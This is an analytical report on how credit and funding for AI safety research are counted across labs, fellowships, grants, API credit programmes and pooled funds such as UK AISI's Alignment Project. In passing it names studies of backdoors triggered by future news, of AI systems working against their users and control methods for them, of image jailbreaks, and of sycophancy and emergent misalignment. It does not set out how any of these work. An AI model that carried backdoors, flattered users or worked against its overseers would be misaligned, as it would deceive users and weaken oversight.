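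Before Anthropic had its own fellowship, outside donors helped pay for its employees' collaborations. In 2023 Perez was supervising four projects with 11 full-time collaborators, eight from MATS and three from universities. He asked for money to pay for computing on the *4 different projects* page of Manifund, a site where donors fund research proposals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had a budget from Manifund to give away, agreed within days to help. That October he added the remaining $200,000 of his budget.

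Perez, an Anthropic employee supervising the outside researchers, reported that two of their projects had led to conference submissions, one on sycophancy (models telling users what they want to hear) and one on models that handle both images and text. The debate project was still running. He expected its experiments to be expensive and wanted more donor money, partly for credits to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

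### The debate paper

The debate project produced one of the best-known papers from these collaborations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how people might supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves. They gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a person or another model, had not read the story and could see only the arguments and any quotations, which software checked against the text.

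Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent when a single model argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and 60 percent with no help. Model judges scored 76, 54 and 48 percent, respectively. Debaters that were better at persuading judges also led them to the truth more often, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more. The authors acknowledge that the result depends on the quotation checks, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it.

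The paper has ten authors and six affiliations. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and Dan Valentine contributed equally. Khan and three others list University College London (UCL), Valentine lists MATS, and Hughes lists MATS and Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company. Two authors list Anthropic alone. Perez lists Anthropic and FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, while Kshitij Sachan lists Anthropic and Redwood Research.

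The table shows the resulting scores. The lead-organisation count follows the contribution statement, which names Khan as the project's leader.

| Rule | UCL | Anthropic | MATS | Speechmatics | Redwood | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-author, split three ways | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead-organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
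| Fractional | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

MATS's score ranges from zero to a full paper, depending on the rule. Among the single-paper rules, its score is highest when the three joint first authors share the credit, because it gets Valentine's third and half of Hughes's. Anthropic gets nothing under any rule based only on who led or came first, although Perez supervised the project and, according to the contribution statement, came up with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". Under Strauss and colleagues' rule of one institution per author, Anthropic would get all of Perez's and Sachan's shares, which would raise its fractional score to 0.40, the same as UCL's.

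The paper does not give enough information to count its funders. Khan had support from a British research council, a charitable fund and a UCL scholarship. MATS paid Hughes and Valentine "for part of the project", and Khan and colleagues also thank Anthropic, FAR AI and the academic access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic for additional funding. They give no amounts. FAR AI's funding probably includes the money from Manifund, which FAR AI had agreed to administer, but the acknowledgement does not mention Manifund.

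### One paper on several lists

MATS and Anthropic have both presented the debate paper as a product of their work. MATS lists "contributions to" the paper among the notable outputs of its summer 2024 cohort and notes that it won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024, it put an asterisk beside papers from its mentors' earlier collaborations with outside researchers, and the debate paper was the first example.

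Both descriptions are accurate about who took part. MATS paid two of the three joint first authors for some of the work, and Anthropic employed four of the people who advised them or built the software. Neither organisation claims to have produced the paper alone, and UCL could fairly list it too. But MATS seems to have the cohort wrong. The paper appeared in February 2024 and Perez's collaborators were already working on it in 2023, so only the award came that summer.

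Anthropic's announcement has asterisks beside 12 different papers, and at least four of them, including the debate paper, also appear on the MATS page for summer 2024. The other three are a study of backdoors (hidden behaviours) that news of future events can trigger, a method for managing AI systems that might be working against their users, and a study of attacks that use images. Adding the two lists together would count all four papers twice. If all six organisations on the debate paper published lists, adding those up would count that paper six times.

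The lists also don't show how much each organisation contributed, though MATS's research page names the fellows separately from the other authors, so readers can count them. The sycophancy paper that Perez supervised has 19 authors, one of whom was a MATS fellow. MATS also lists *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, which tests how well AI agents do machine-learning research and has one fellow among its 23 authors. Each paper presumably adds one to the total of 215, as does a paper that two fellows mostly wrote themselves. That total is the number of publications that involved a fellow, which is reasonable for MATS to report, but it can't be compared with a fractional count of a lab's papers.

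To avoid double counting, a tally should start with the papers and merge duplicates before applying a counting rule. Matching titles is not enough, because a paper's title can change. Anthropic lists a study of image attacks as *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, while MATS uses its later title, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Dates are unreliable too. *Emergent Misalignment* is about how training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly elsewhere. MATS dates it to February 2025 on its research page but to May 2026 on its page for the winter 2025 cohort. A count by year based on the cohort page would place the paper more than a year too late.

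## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and Safety Fellowship

OpenAI has funded outside safety research in two different ways. In December 2023 it launched the Superalignment Fast Grants for researchers who stayed at their own institutions and proposed their own projects. In 2026 it started the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which resembles Anthropic's programme and pairs fellows with mentors on OpenAI's staff. A fellowship paper could easily have an OpenAI author, while a grant-funded paper need not have one. Under most counts, OpenAI would therefore get some credit for the first paper and none for the second, even if it paid for both.

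### What the Fast Grants offered

The grants came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company formed in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Developers already trained models to behave well by having people judge their answers. OpenAI argued in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that this may no longer work once models do things people can't evaluate. For example, if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably check whether the code was dangerous.

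OpenAI ran the $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in AI safety. Applications were due on 18 February 2024. OpenAI received about 2,700 proposals and funded about 50, or fewer than 2 percent.

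The student stipend came to about $1,440 a week, a little less than MATS now pays and well under half of Anthropic's $3,850. But OpenAI could support a student for a full year with $150,000, whereas Anthropic now spends about $125,000 on a fellow for four months.

OpenAI also had less say in the research than Anthropic has in its fellows' projects. Applicants wrote their own proposals, and the announcement doesn't mention mentors. OpenAI published a list of topics it particularly wanted to fund, and the first was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor. The idea was the team's own, and Collin Burns, one of its members, presented it as a new research direction in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk he gave just before the team published its first paper on the subject. The other topics, such as interpretability and honesty,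 were much broader. Grantees who took up weak-to-strong generalisation were therefore following OpenAI's lead, while those who studied interpretability might well have done the same work with other funding.

### Which institutions received the money

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of grantees or their results. The best substitute is the tax return of the nonprofit that governs the company, since American charities must report their larger grants to domestic organisations. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 payments for a "Superalignment Research Grant".

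| Institution | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
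| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

These payments almost certainly came from the Fast Grants programme, though they are not labelled "Fast Grant". Every payment is above the programme's $100,000 minimum, and the one to Virginia matches a Fast Grant to Yu Meng, a researcher there. The payments of exactly $150,000 to Cornell and Pennsylvania were probably student fellowships.

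Most of the money on the list went to well-known universities. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon together received 39 percent, and the top four institutions received 60 percent. The only recipient outside academia was EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

The list covers about half of the $10 million. If it contains 14 of the 50 awards and OpenAI spent the full amount, the other 36 would have averaged about $141,000. That is less than a single student fellowship, so some of the larger payments probably combine several awards to the same university.

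It is unclear who paid for the rest. In the same return, the nonprofit said it had not given more than $5,000 to foreign organisations, or to individuals in the United States or abroad. Someone else, such as the company or Schmidt, must have paid for any Fast Grants to those recipients, unless the nonprofit paid for them in a different year.

Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a database for nonprofits seeking grants, wrongly dates the same payments to 2025. This may be because the nonprofit signed its 2024 return in November 2025. Someone who combined the two sources without noticing the error could count $4.9 million twice.

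### How much of the money was Schmidt's

OpenAI's announcement does not give Schmidt's share of the funding. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes it only as "a portion". A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI publicised and administered the programme. The commenter gave no source.

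The nonprofit's accounts are consistent with that claim. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists contributions of $5,023,159, up from $1,611 the year before. Contributions fell to $4,433 in 2024. If Schmidt gave through the nonprofit, he probably gave about $5 million in 2023, half of the advertised total.

That sum is also close to the $4,927,000 the nonprofit paid for superalignment research the next year. Perhaps the nonprofit received Schmidt's half and passed it on to American institutions, while the company paid OpenAI's half directly. In that case, all the money in the table above would have come from Schmidt.

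This is only a guess. American charities can generally keep their donors' names out of their public tax returns, and the $5 million could have come from the company or from several people. The nonprofit also held assets of $22.7 million at the end of 2023, so it could have afforded the grants without a new gift.

The programme's size is also slightly uncertain. OpenAI had planned to offer more than $2 million in prizes, but according to a note on Burns's talk, that money went to the Fast Grants instead. The $10 million may or may not include it.

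### Yu Meng's grant

Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, received one of the 50 grants. It was worth $200,000, which is the average if OpenAI divided $10 million among 50 recipients. At Anthropic's current rates, the same money would pay for slightly more than one and a half fellows.

Suppose Meng and a doctoral student use the grant to write a paper with nobody from OpenAI. Both list Virginia as their affiliation and thank the programme in the acknowledgements. Virginia would get full credit for the paper in an any-affiliation, first-author or fractional count, and almost certainly in a lead-organisation count, while OpenAI would get no credit in any of the four.

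A funder count is more complicated. Suppose also that the grant pays the student while the university pays Meng's salary, so that each accounts for half of the paper. OpenAI's score then depends on how much of the grant was Schmidt's money:

| Schmidt's part of the grant | OpenAI | Schmidt | University of Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

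A count based on acknowledgements could give OpenAI a higher score than any of these. Meng would have little reason to thank the university for a salary, and the programme's name includes OpenAI but not Schmidt. If the acknowledgements named only the "OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants", someone counting would probably credit OpenAI with the whole paper.

A score of zero for OpenAI fairly reflects who did the research. Meng would have proposed the project and supervised the student, and OpenAI would have contributed only money and the decision to choose this proposal over others. But the same score is misleading as a measure of how much research is financially independent of the frontier labs, because a reader who saw only the affiliations would think that no AI company was involved.

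If the student took a job at OpenAI before the paper came out and listed the company as a second affiliation, OpenAI's score would rise from 0 to 1 in an any-affiliation count and from 0 to 0.25 in a fractional count.

### Finding the papers

Without a list of grantees, the only way to find all the papers from the programme is to search acknowledgements, but the grants have at least three names. OpenAI called the programme "Superalignment Fast Grants" and the student awards the "OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship", while its nonprofit used "Superalignment Research Grant" in its tax return. Authors could use any of these names, or just thank OpenAI. Such a thank-you could also be for free API credits or a different grant, such as the $333,333 that the nonprofit gave the Center for AI Safety in 2024.

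Such a search would surely miss some papers, and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether it had found nearly all of the programme's output or less than half. If it found no papers for a grant, an outsider couldn't tell whether the grant had failed or its recipient had forgotten to mention the funding. MATS, by contrast, publishes a list of its fellows' papers, so an outsider can check a search against it.

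The tax return helps only a little, because it lists institutions, not researchers. That may be enough for Virginia, which has one grant whose recipient is known. But many people work on AI at Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, so knowing that the university received $950,000 does not show which papers the money paid for. According to Best of AI, the Superalignment team promised that grantees' work would be public, but that does not require anyone to collect it in one place.

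The gap probably makes OpenAI look less generous than Anthropic. Anthropic staff often co-author papers by the company's fellows, so Anthropic gets credit even in a count that ignores funding. Papers funded by the Fast Grants may mention OpenAI only in the acknowledgments, if at all.

### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026), after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI had promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, so if it kept to that schedule, grantees heard by mid-March at the latest. They would have had about two months to work before the team was dissolved, and the student fellowships lasted a year, so nearly all of the research must have come out after the team that commissioned it was gone.

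"The funder" could then mean the nonprofit, Schmidt, or the OpenAI employees who designed the programme and presumably chose the winners. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, made at least the payments listed in its return. Schmidt supplied an unknown part of the money. OpenAI names 18 contributors to the announcement, including Leike, Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Manifund donor who backed Ethan Perez's projects.

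OpenAI and Schmidt paid for the work, and the team's later dissolution does not matter for tracing that money. But people also use funding as evidence of how seriously a company takes safety, and for that purpose a paper from 2025 is misleading, because it reflects a decision OpenAI made in early 2024 on the advice of a team it closed soon afterwards. A funder count meant to measure a company's commitment should therefore use the year of the grant rather than the year of the paper.

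In-house research has a similar lag. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper on using language models to find mistakes in other models' work, came out in the summer, after the Superalignment team had closed. Its authors thank Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". At least some of the company's superalignment work was therefore still published, and any count would rightly credit it to OpenAI, whose employees did it.

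### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, slightly longer than Anthropic's standard four months. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI's staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which also houses Anthropic's fellows. Applicants had to send questions to a Constellation address, so Constellation probably also does some of the administration.

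The Safety Fellowship covers a broader range of subjects than the Fast Grants, which concentrated on superhuman systems. It includes safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents, severe misuse, privacy and ethics. Delaney and colleagues would probably exclude some of the privacy and ethics projects, but Strauss and colleagues define the field more widely and would be more likely to include them.

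OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end of the fellowship, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. A count of papers would miss any benchmark or dataset released without a paper. Fellows receive API credits but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows work under a similar limit, though OpenAI states it more firmly.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July. By early December it did not appear to have published their names or said how many there were. The fellows still have two months left, so most of their papers will presumably come out in 2027, and it is too early to know which affiliations they will list or how often their mentors will be authors. Unless OpenAI publishes the fellows' names before then, their papers will be as hard to trace as those from the Fast Grants, at least when no mentor is an author.

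### Whether outside funding replaces in-house research

The fellowship attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI announced it. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. The Next Web added a third team to the list:

- Superalignment, dissolved in May 2024;
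- AGI Readiness, dissolved in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left;
- Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months.

The Next Web's complaint is that the fellowship keeps safety researchers at arm's length instead of rebuilding what the company had inside.

The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI could not have arranged a fellowship with fixed dates, mentors and a workspace in a few hours. It may still have chosen that day for the announcement, since the journalists had already asked to interview its researchers and it must have known an article was coming.

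The limits on what fellows can do are a better reason for concern. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power over four years. A fellow with API credits has nothing comparable, and can't examine a model before its release or change how the company trains it without access to internal systems. Outsiders can do plenty of useful research on public models, but funding more of them would not replace this part of an internal team's work.

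It is harder to show that OpenAI replaced in-house safety research with outside funding. The Fast Grants began while the Superalignment team was still active, and the team ran them, so outside funding is not always a sign of retreat. Closing a team also does not necessarily end its members' research. In its return for 2024, OpenAI describes new in-house safety work, including a method that teaches models the text of their safety rules directly. The Next Web reports that by early 2026 most of the people closely associated with safety oversight had left or moved to vaguely defined roles. That is troubling, but it has more to do with who was in charge than with how much research the company did. Settling the question would require the number of staff and the amount of computing devoted to safety before and after each closure, which The Next Web does not give.

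*The New Yorker* also reported that OpenAI had removed safety from its tax filings, which is partly right. OpenAI's 2023 return described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2024 return dropped the word "safely". The further claim, that OpenAI dropped safety from its most significant activities, is less convincing. The form has a single line for the "mission or most significant activities", and OpenAI gave its mission in both years. Its longer description of its work in 2024 still mentions safety research several times, and the same return includes the $4.9 million in superalignment grants.

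OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web published its article. Its closest thing to a defence came two months earlier, when it gave money to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside safety research. Business Today (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that "independent research remains essential" and that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit one organisation's plans. That is a good argument for adding outside research to in-house work, but not for replacing in-house work with it. The argument also applies better to the Fast Grants than to the fellowship, because OpenAI's mentors may well steer fellows towards questions that interest OpenAI.

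If a company did move its safety research outside, counts of papers would record the change in an odd way. Imagine three papers with two authors each. Two OpenAI employees write the first. A fellow who lists Constellation writes the second with an OpenAI mentor, and is its first author. The third is the paper by Meng and a student. OpenAI's scores would be:

| Rule | In-house paper | Fellowship paper | Fast Grant paper |
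|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fractional | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Funder, by authors' pay | 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

If fellowship papers replaced in-house papers, OpenAI's credit would halve in a fractional count, fall to zero in a first-author count, and stay the same in an any-affiliation count. Someone using either of the first two counts could conclude that safety research had become less dependent on OpenAI, even though OpenAI was still paying every author and supervising the work.

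## Free computing and model credits for academics

AI companies also give outside researchers free use of their products. The researchers usually stay at their own institutions and choose their own questions, as they did under OpenAI's Fast Grants, but they receive a balance on an account instead of cash. The gifts take several forms:

- API credits, which pay for sending requests to a company's finished models;
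- fine-tuning credits, which pay for training an existing model further on the researcher's own data;
- cloud time, the use of processors in a data centre to run whatever software the researcher likes;
- access to things the company does not sell, such as unreleased models or records of how customers use its products.

Anyone with a budget can buy model credits or cloud time, so a gift of either saves the researcher money. Access to an unreleased model has to come from the company developing it, which can grant access without paying anyone.

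### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for research on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. The credits last 12 months and work only with publicly available models. The $1,000 maximum is a hundredth of the smallest Fast Grant and equals about two days of an Anthropic fellow's computing budget, which is about $15,000 a month. But one recipient reported a $5,000 award in *Researcher Access Program application*, a post on OpenAI's forum, and said the credits had not arrived weeks later.

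OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or to apply through a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI particularly wants to help researchers with little money. Recipients who move to another university can't transfer their credits and must apply again.

OpenAI puts few conditions on publication. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, it welcomes papers about its API and asks researchers to report any security problems they find. It does not ask to approve papers, and an older version of the policy made advance notice optional. There is no rule about acknowledgements either, so authors decide whether to mention the credits.

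Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offers free API credits for work on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. It covers the standard models but not unreleased or experimental ones. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company gave selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale.

A similar Anthropic scheme for scientists offered researchers at universities and nonprofits up to $20,000 in credits for six months, with no conditions on publication. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* raised the limit to $50,000 per project and opened the scheme to any researcher.

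### Thinking Machines' safety grants

Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suggested topics included safeguards that survive later training and ways to estimate the worst an attacker could do with a released model, but applicants could propose others. The company had recently released two open-weight models of its own, so it has an obvious use for research on the suggested topics.

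Thinking Machines Lab offers successful applicants up to six months of support with scheduled check-ins, according to its *Safety Research Grants* page. Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary, and the company planned to review proposals within a week. The check-ins provide more contact than OpenAI's scheme does, but much less than a mentor would. Most of the resulting papers will presumably come out in 2027.

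Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), any adult can apply, with or without an institution, except the company's own staff, contractors and their close families, people in embargoed countries, and government employees outside accredited academic institutions. The last exclusion would rule out staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The credits expire after 12 months. The company won't pay the overhead that universities often charge on research grants, so a university has to waive it or find the money elsewhere.

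Thinking Machines sets much stricter conditions on publication than OpenAI. Recipients own their work and don't have to publish it, but if they do, they must use an open licence. Before publishing anything that mentions the company or uses its materials, they must send it a copy and wait for written approval. An acknowledgement counts as a mention, so any paper that thanks the company for a grant needs this approval, and the company must also approve the wording of the acknowledgement.

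This could force an author to break one rule or the other at NeurIPS, where she has to disclose such support, if the company was slow to approve the wording. There is no sign that Thinking Machines has ever blocked a paper, and it may only want to protect its trade secrets and its name. The same clause appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), which cover a cash grant of $100,000, so it is not specific to credits.

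This could make the papers easier or harder to count. Standard wording would make them easier to find than those from OpenAI's Fast Grants. But if Thinking Machines withheld approval for an acknowledgement, the paper would look as if the company had not supported it. Recipients also agree not to imply any affiliation with the company, so its total should be zero in any count based on affiliations.

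### Seven supporters on one paper

Credits cause the most trouble in counts based on acknowledgements, because thanking a lab for credits looks much like thanking it for a salary. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It studies the people and models that judge which of two AI answers is better, often with only loose instructions.

The authors asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. Where the principles agreed on an answer, human judges preferred the other one 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. GPT-4o went against the agreed answer less than 1 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also judged how well the answers followed the principles. The authors warn that relying on GPT-4o could favour its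 own perspective over human values.

OpenAI's model was therefore the measuring instrument for the whole study. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank OpenAI for GPT-4o credits "that enabled our experiments", but they don't give an amount. They also name six other supporters:

- the Flemish Government;
- FWO, the Flemish research foundation;
- the European Union;
- the US National Science Foundation;
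- Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, which supported one author;
- Apple, whose fellowship supported another.

None of the six authors lists OpenAI or Apple as an affiliation, so neither company gets any credit in the any-affiliation, first-author or fractional counts. In the fractional count, Harvard gets 0.72 of the paper, and Ghent, Oxford and São Paulo share the rest.

Counting funders gives very different results. The table shows three versions that give equal weight to every supporter or every grant. The last counts 11 separate items because the paper lists four FWO project numbers and two American grants.

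| Method | OpenAI | Apple | Five public funders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full paper for each supporter | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Equal split among supporters | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Equal split among grants and awards | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

In all three, OpenAI's credits count as much as a fellowship that may have supported a researcher for years. If the fellowship was Lucas Monteiro Paes's only income, a count based on who paid each author would give Apple a sixth of the paper and OpenAI nothing.

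Counting by value would also give OpenAI very little credit for the paper. If the model credits were worth $1,000, the current limit, and the paper's other support came to $100,000, OpenAI would get about 0.01 of the paper, a fourteenth of what it would get if all supporters shared the credit equally. The authors may have received their model credits before OpenAI revised the programme in February 2025, so the award could have been larger, but even $5,000 would give OpenAI only about 0.05.

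The acknowledgements also omit some providers of computing. The authors tested DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through their APIs but thank neither company, presumably because they paid for those requests. They thank one person for helping them get access to computing resources but don't say who owned them. If those resources were also a gift, the paper had an eighth supporter that readers can't identify from the acknowledgements.

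### What a credit is worth

Counting by value requires a price for the credits, but the companies' legal terms don't provide one. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) state that its credits "have no equivalent value in fiat currency", and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) state that its credits have "no cash value". Both companies prohibit customers from selling or transferring them. Credits are still worth something to a researcher who would otherwise have to pay, but without a resale market, the only public price is the company's own list price.

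The list price may be far above the company's cost. In Antra's *Economics of Claude 3 inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author estimates the cost of a large experiment on Claude 3 Opus. The experiment uses 320 million tokens, the fragments of words by which companies charge:

- list price: 320 × $15 per million tokens = $4,800
- servers: 13 hours × $35 = $455

On these figures, the experiment would cost Anthropic less than a tenth of the list price. The estimate is very rough. Antra guessed the model's size and Anthropic's hardware discount, and credits this part of the calculation to Claude Sonnet 4. Antra also gives the number of variations in the experiment as 20 in one sentence but uses 200 in the calculation. Using 20 would reduce both costs by the same factor, so the ratio would not change.

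The cost also depends on how busy the servers are. If they would otherwise be idle, $455 is about right or too high. If they are full, the free experiment displaces paying customers, and the company could lose nearly the whole $4,800. Researchers add to the cost by running their experiments at the same times, such as just before conference deadlines, so the company has to keep spare capacity for them.

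The same credits may have a different value to a researcher. Someone who would have bought $4,800 of computing anyway saves $4,800, but someone who would have run a smaller experiment gains less. Credits can't pay a student or buy equipment, so most researchers would surely prefer the same amount in cash.

The amount is usually missing, as it is in the debate paper. MATS is unusual in publishing a dollar value for most of the credits it receives. Even naming the programme may not make clear what an author received. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's grants for economists included $10,000 to $50,000 in cash and $5,000 in API credits, so an economist who thanks the programme for "support" could mean either or both.

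A list of awards can also overstate how much support researchers received. If a researcher uses only $10,000 of a $50,000 grant before it expires, the list would still show $50,000.

### Paying for research and permitting it

The price of the credits is a reasonable measure of what OpenAI's gift contributed, even though Buyl and colleagues couldn't have studied GPT-4o without access to it. They could probably have paid for that access out of a public grant. They could also have had another model judge the principles, though the results would have been somewhat different. The gift saved them money. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-4o to the public made the study possible, but OpenAI doesn't get credit for every paper by a paying customer.

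A study's funder and its model supplier can easily be different organizations. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months and offered, among other things, quick grants for API credits. A paper that used such a grant to study Claude would be funded by a charity but use a model supplied by Anthropic.

The funder is sometimes hard to identify. The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute runs a competition for Claude credits, described in its *Claude API Credit Award* (2026). Awards are worth up to $100,000, probably Canadian, since applicants must budget in Canadian dollars. The institute chooses the winners and requires a report from each. It is the funder if it bought the credits, but if Anthropic donated them, Anthropic is the funder, even though authors might well thank only the institute.

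Grant money alone can't buy access to a model that its developer has withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API in October 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*, so nobody can now repeat that part of the "Discretion" study there. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access for continuing and comparative studies. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it still offers through the API by request, but even well-funded researchers need the company's approval.

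Early access to unreleased models is a similar form of support. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early use of models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited use to safety research and prohibited training other models on the outputs. The terms offered access but no money, so a count of funders would probably miss this help, even though a paper about an unreleased model could not exist without it.

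Free credits don't come with special permissions. Researchers with OpenAI's credits must follow its ordinary usage policies, and those who lose their accounts because of safety work have to appeal. Anthropic's science scheme doesn't exempt people who test the company's safeguards by trying to break them. A biologist with $50,000 in Anthropic credits can't use them for professional biology questions on its Claude Fable models, which block such requests because of the risk of misuse.

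The clearest case of permission without a grant is a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 and describes in *Enabling independent research* (2026). It let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers chose their own questions and saw only summary data. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but it could not stop them from publishing inconvenient results. Its right of review was much narrower than the one Thinking Machines claims over its grantees' papers.

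If METR paid its own researchers, Anthropic would get no credit for their paper in a count based on who paid the authors. It would also get none in a count based on affiliations, unless one of its employees was an author. Zero is a fair score for funding, but no other company could have supplied those conversations. A dataset of safety papers could record Anthropic's contribution by listing who paid in one column and whose permission the authors needed in another. METR would then be listed as the funder and Anthropic as the company whose permission was needed.

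## Funds that pool company money with public and charitable money

Some company money reaches researchers through shared funds, where it mixes with money from governments and charities. A paper may name only the fund, so readers have to find out for themselves who paid into it and how much.

One of the largest of these funds is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Schmidt Sciences, and British and Canadian public bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, this brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI gives no figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or AWS.

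OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs, was worth $7.5 million. That is three quarters of the advertised size of the Fast Grants programme, which OpenAI ran itself.

### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grants

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101 proposals in the first round. UK AISI assigns "research sponsors" to review the initial proposals and help shortlisted applicants improve them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses the full applications, and a selection board makes the decisions. Sixty projects won grants, or about 7 percent of applications, compared with fewer than 2 percent for the Fast Grants.

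OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does "not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", and only allows the fund to support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to announce its decisions in November, three months before OpenAI announced its gift.

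OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI, however. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and AWS were already backers when UK AISI wrote the guidance, so they could have scored applications in the first round, but UK AISI does not say whether they did. OpenAI could presumably score applications in a later round, though its statement suggests it doesn't intend to.

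The fund's advisers, who UK AISI says guide its direction and research focus, are another possible source of influence. They include Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. This doesn't show that the advisers chose projects, and UK AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account. But a company could influence a fund more by helping to set its research priorities than by paying for a fifth of its grants.

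UK AISI has a much better claim to credit for the research than OpenAI does. It ran the competition, helped applicants develop their proposals, and typically holds monthly calls with the winners, while OpenAI did none of these things. UK AISI is still less involved than an Anthropic fellow's mentor.

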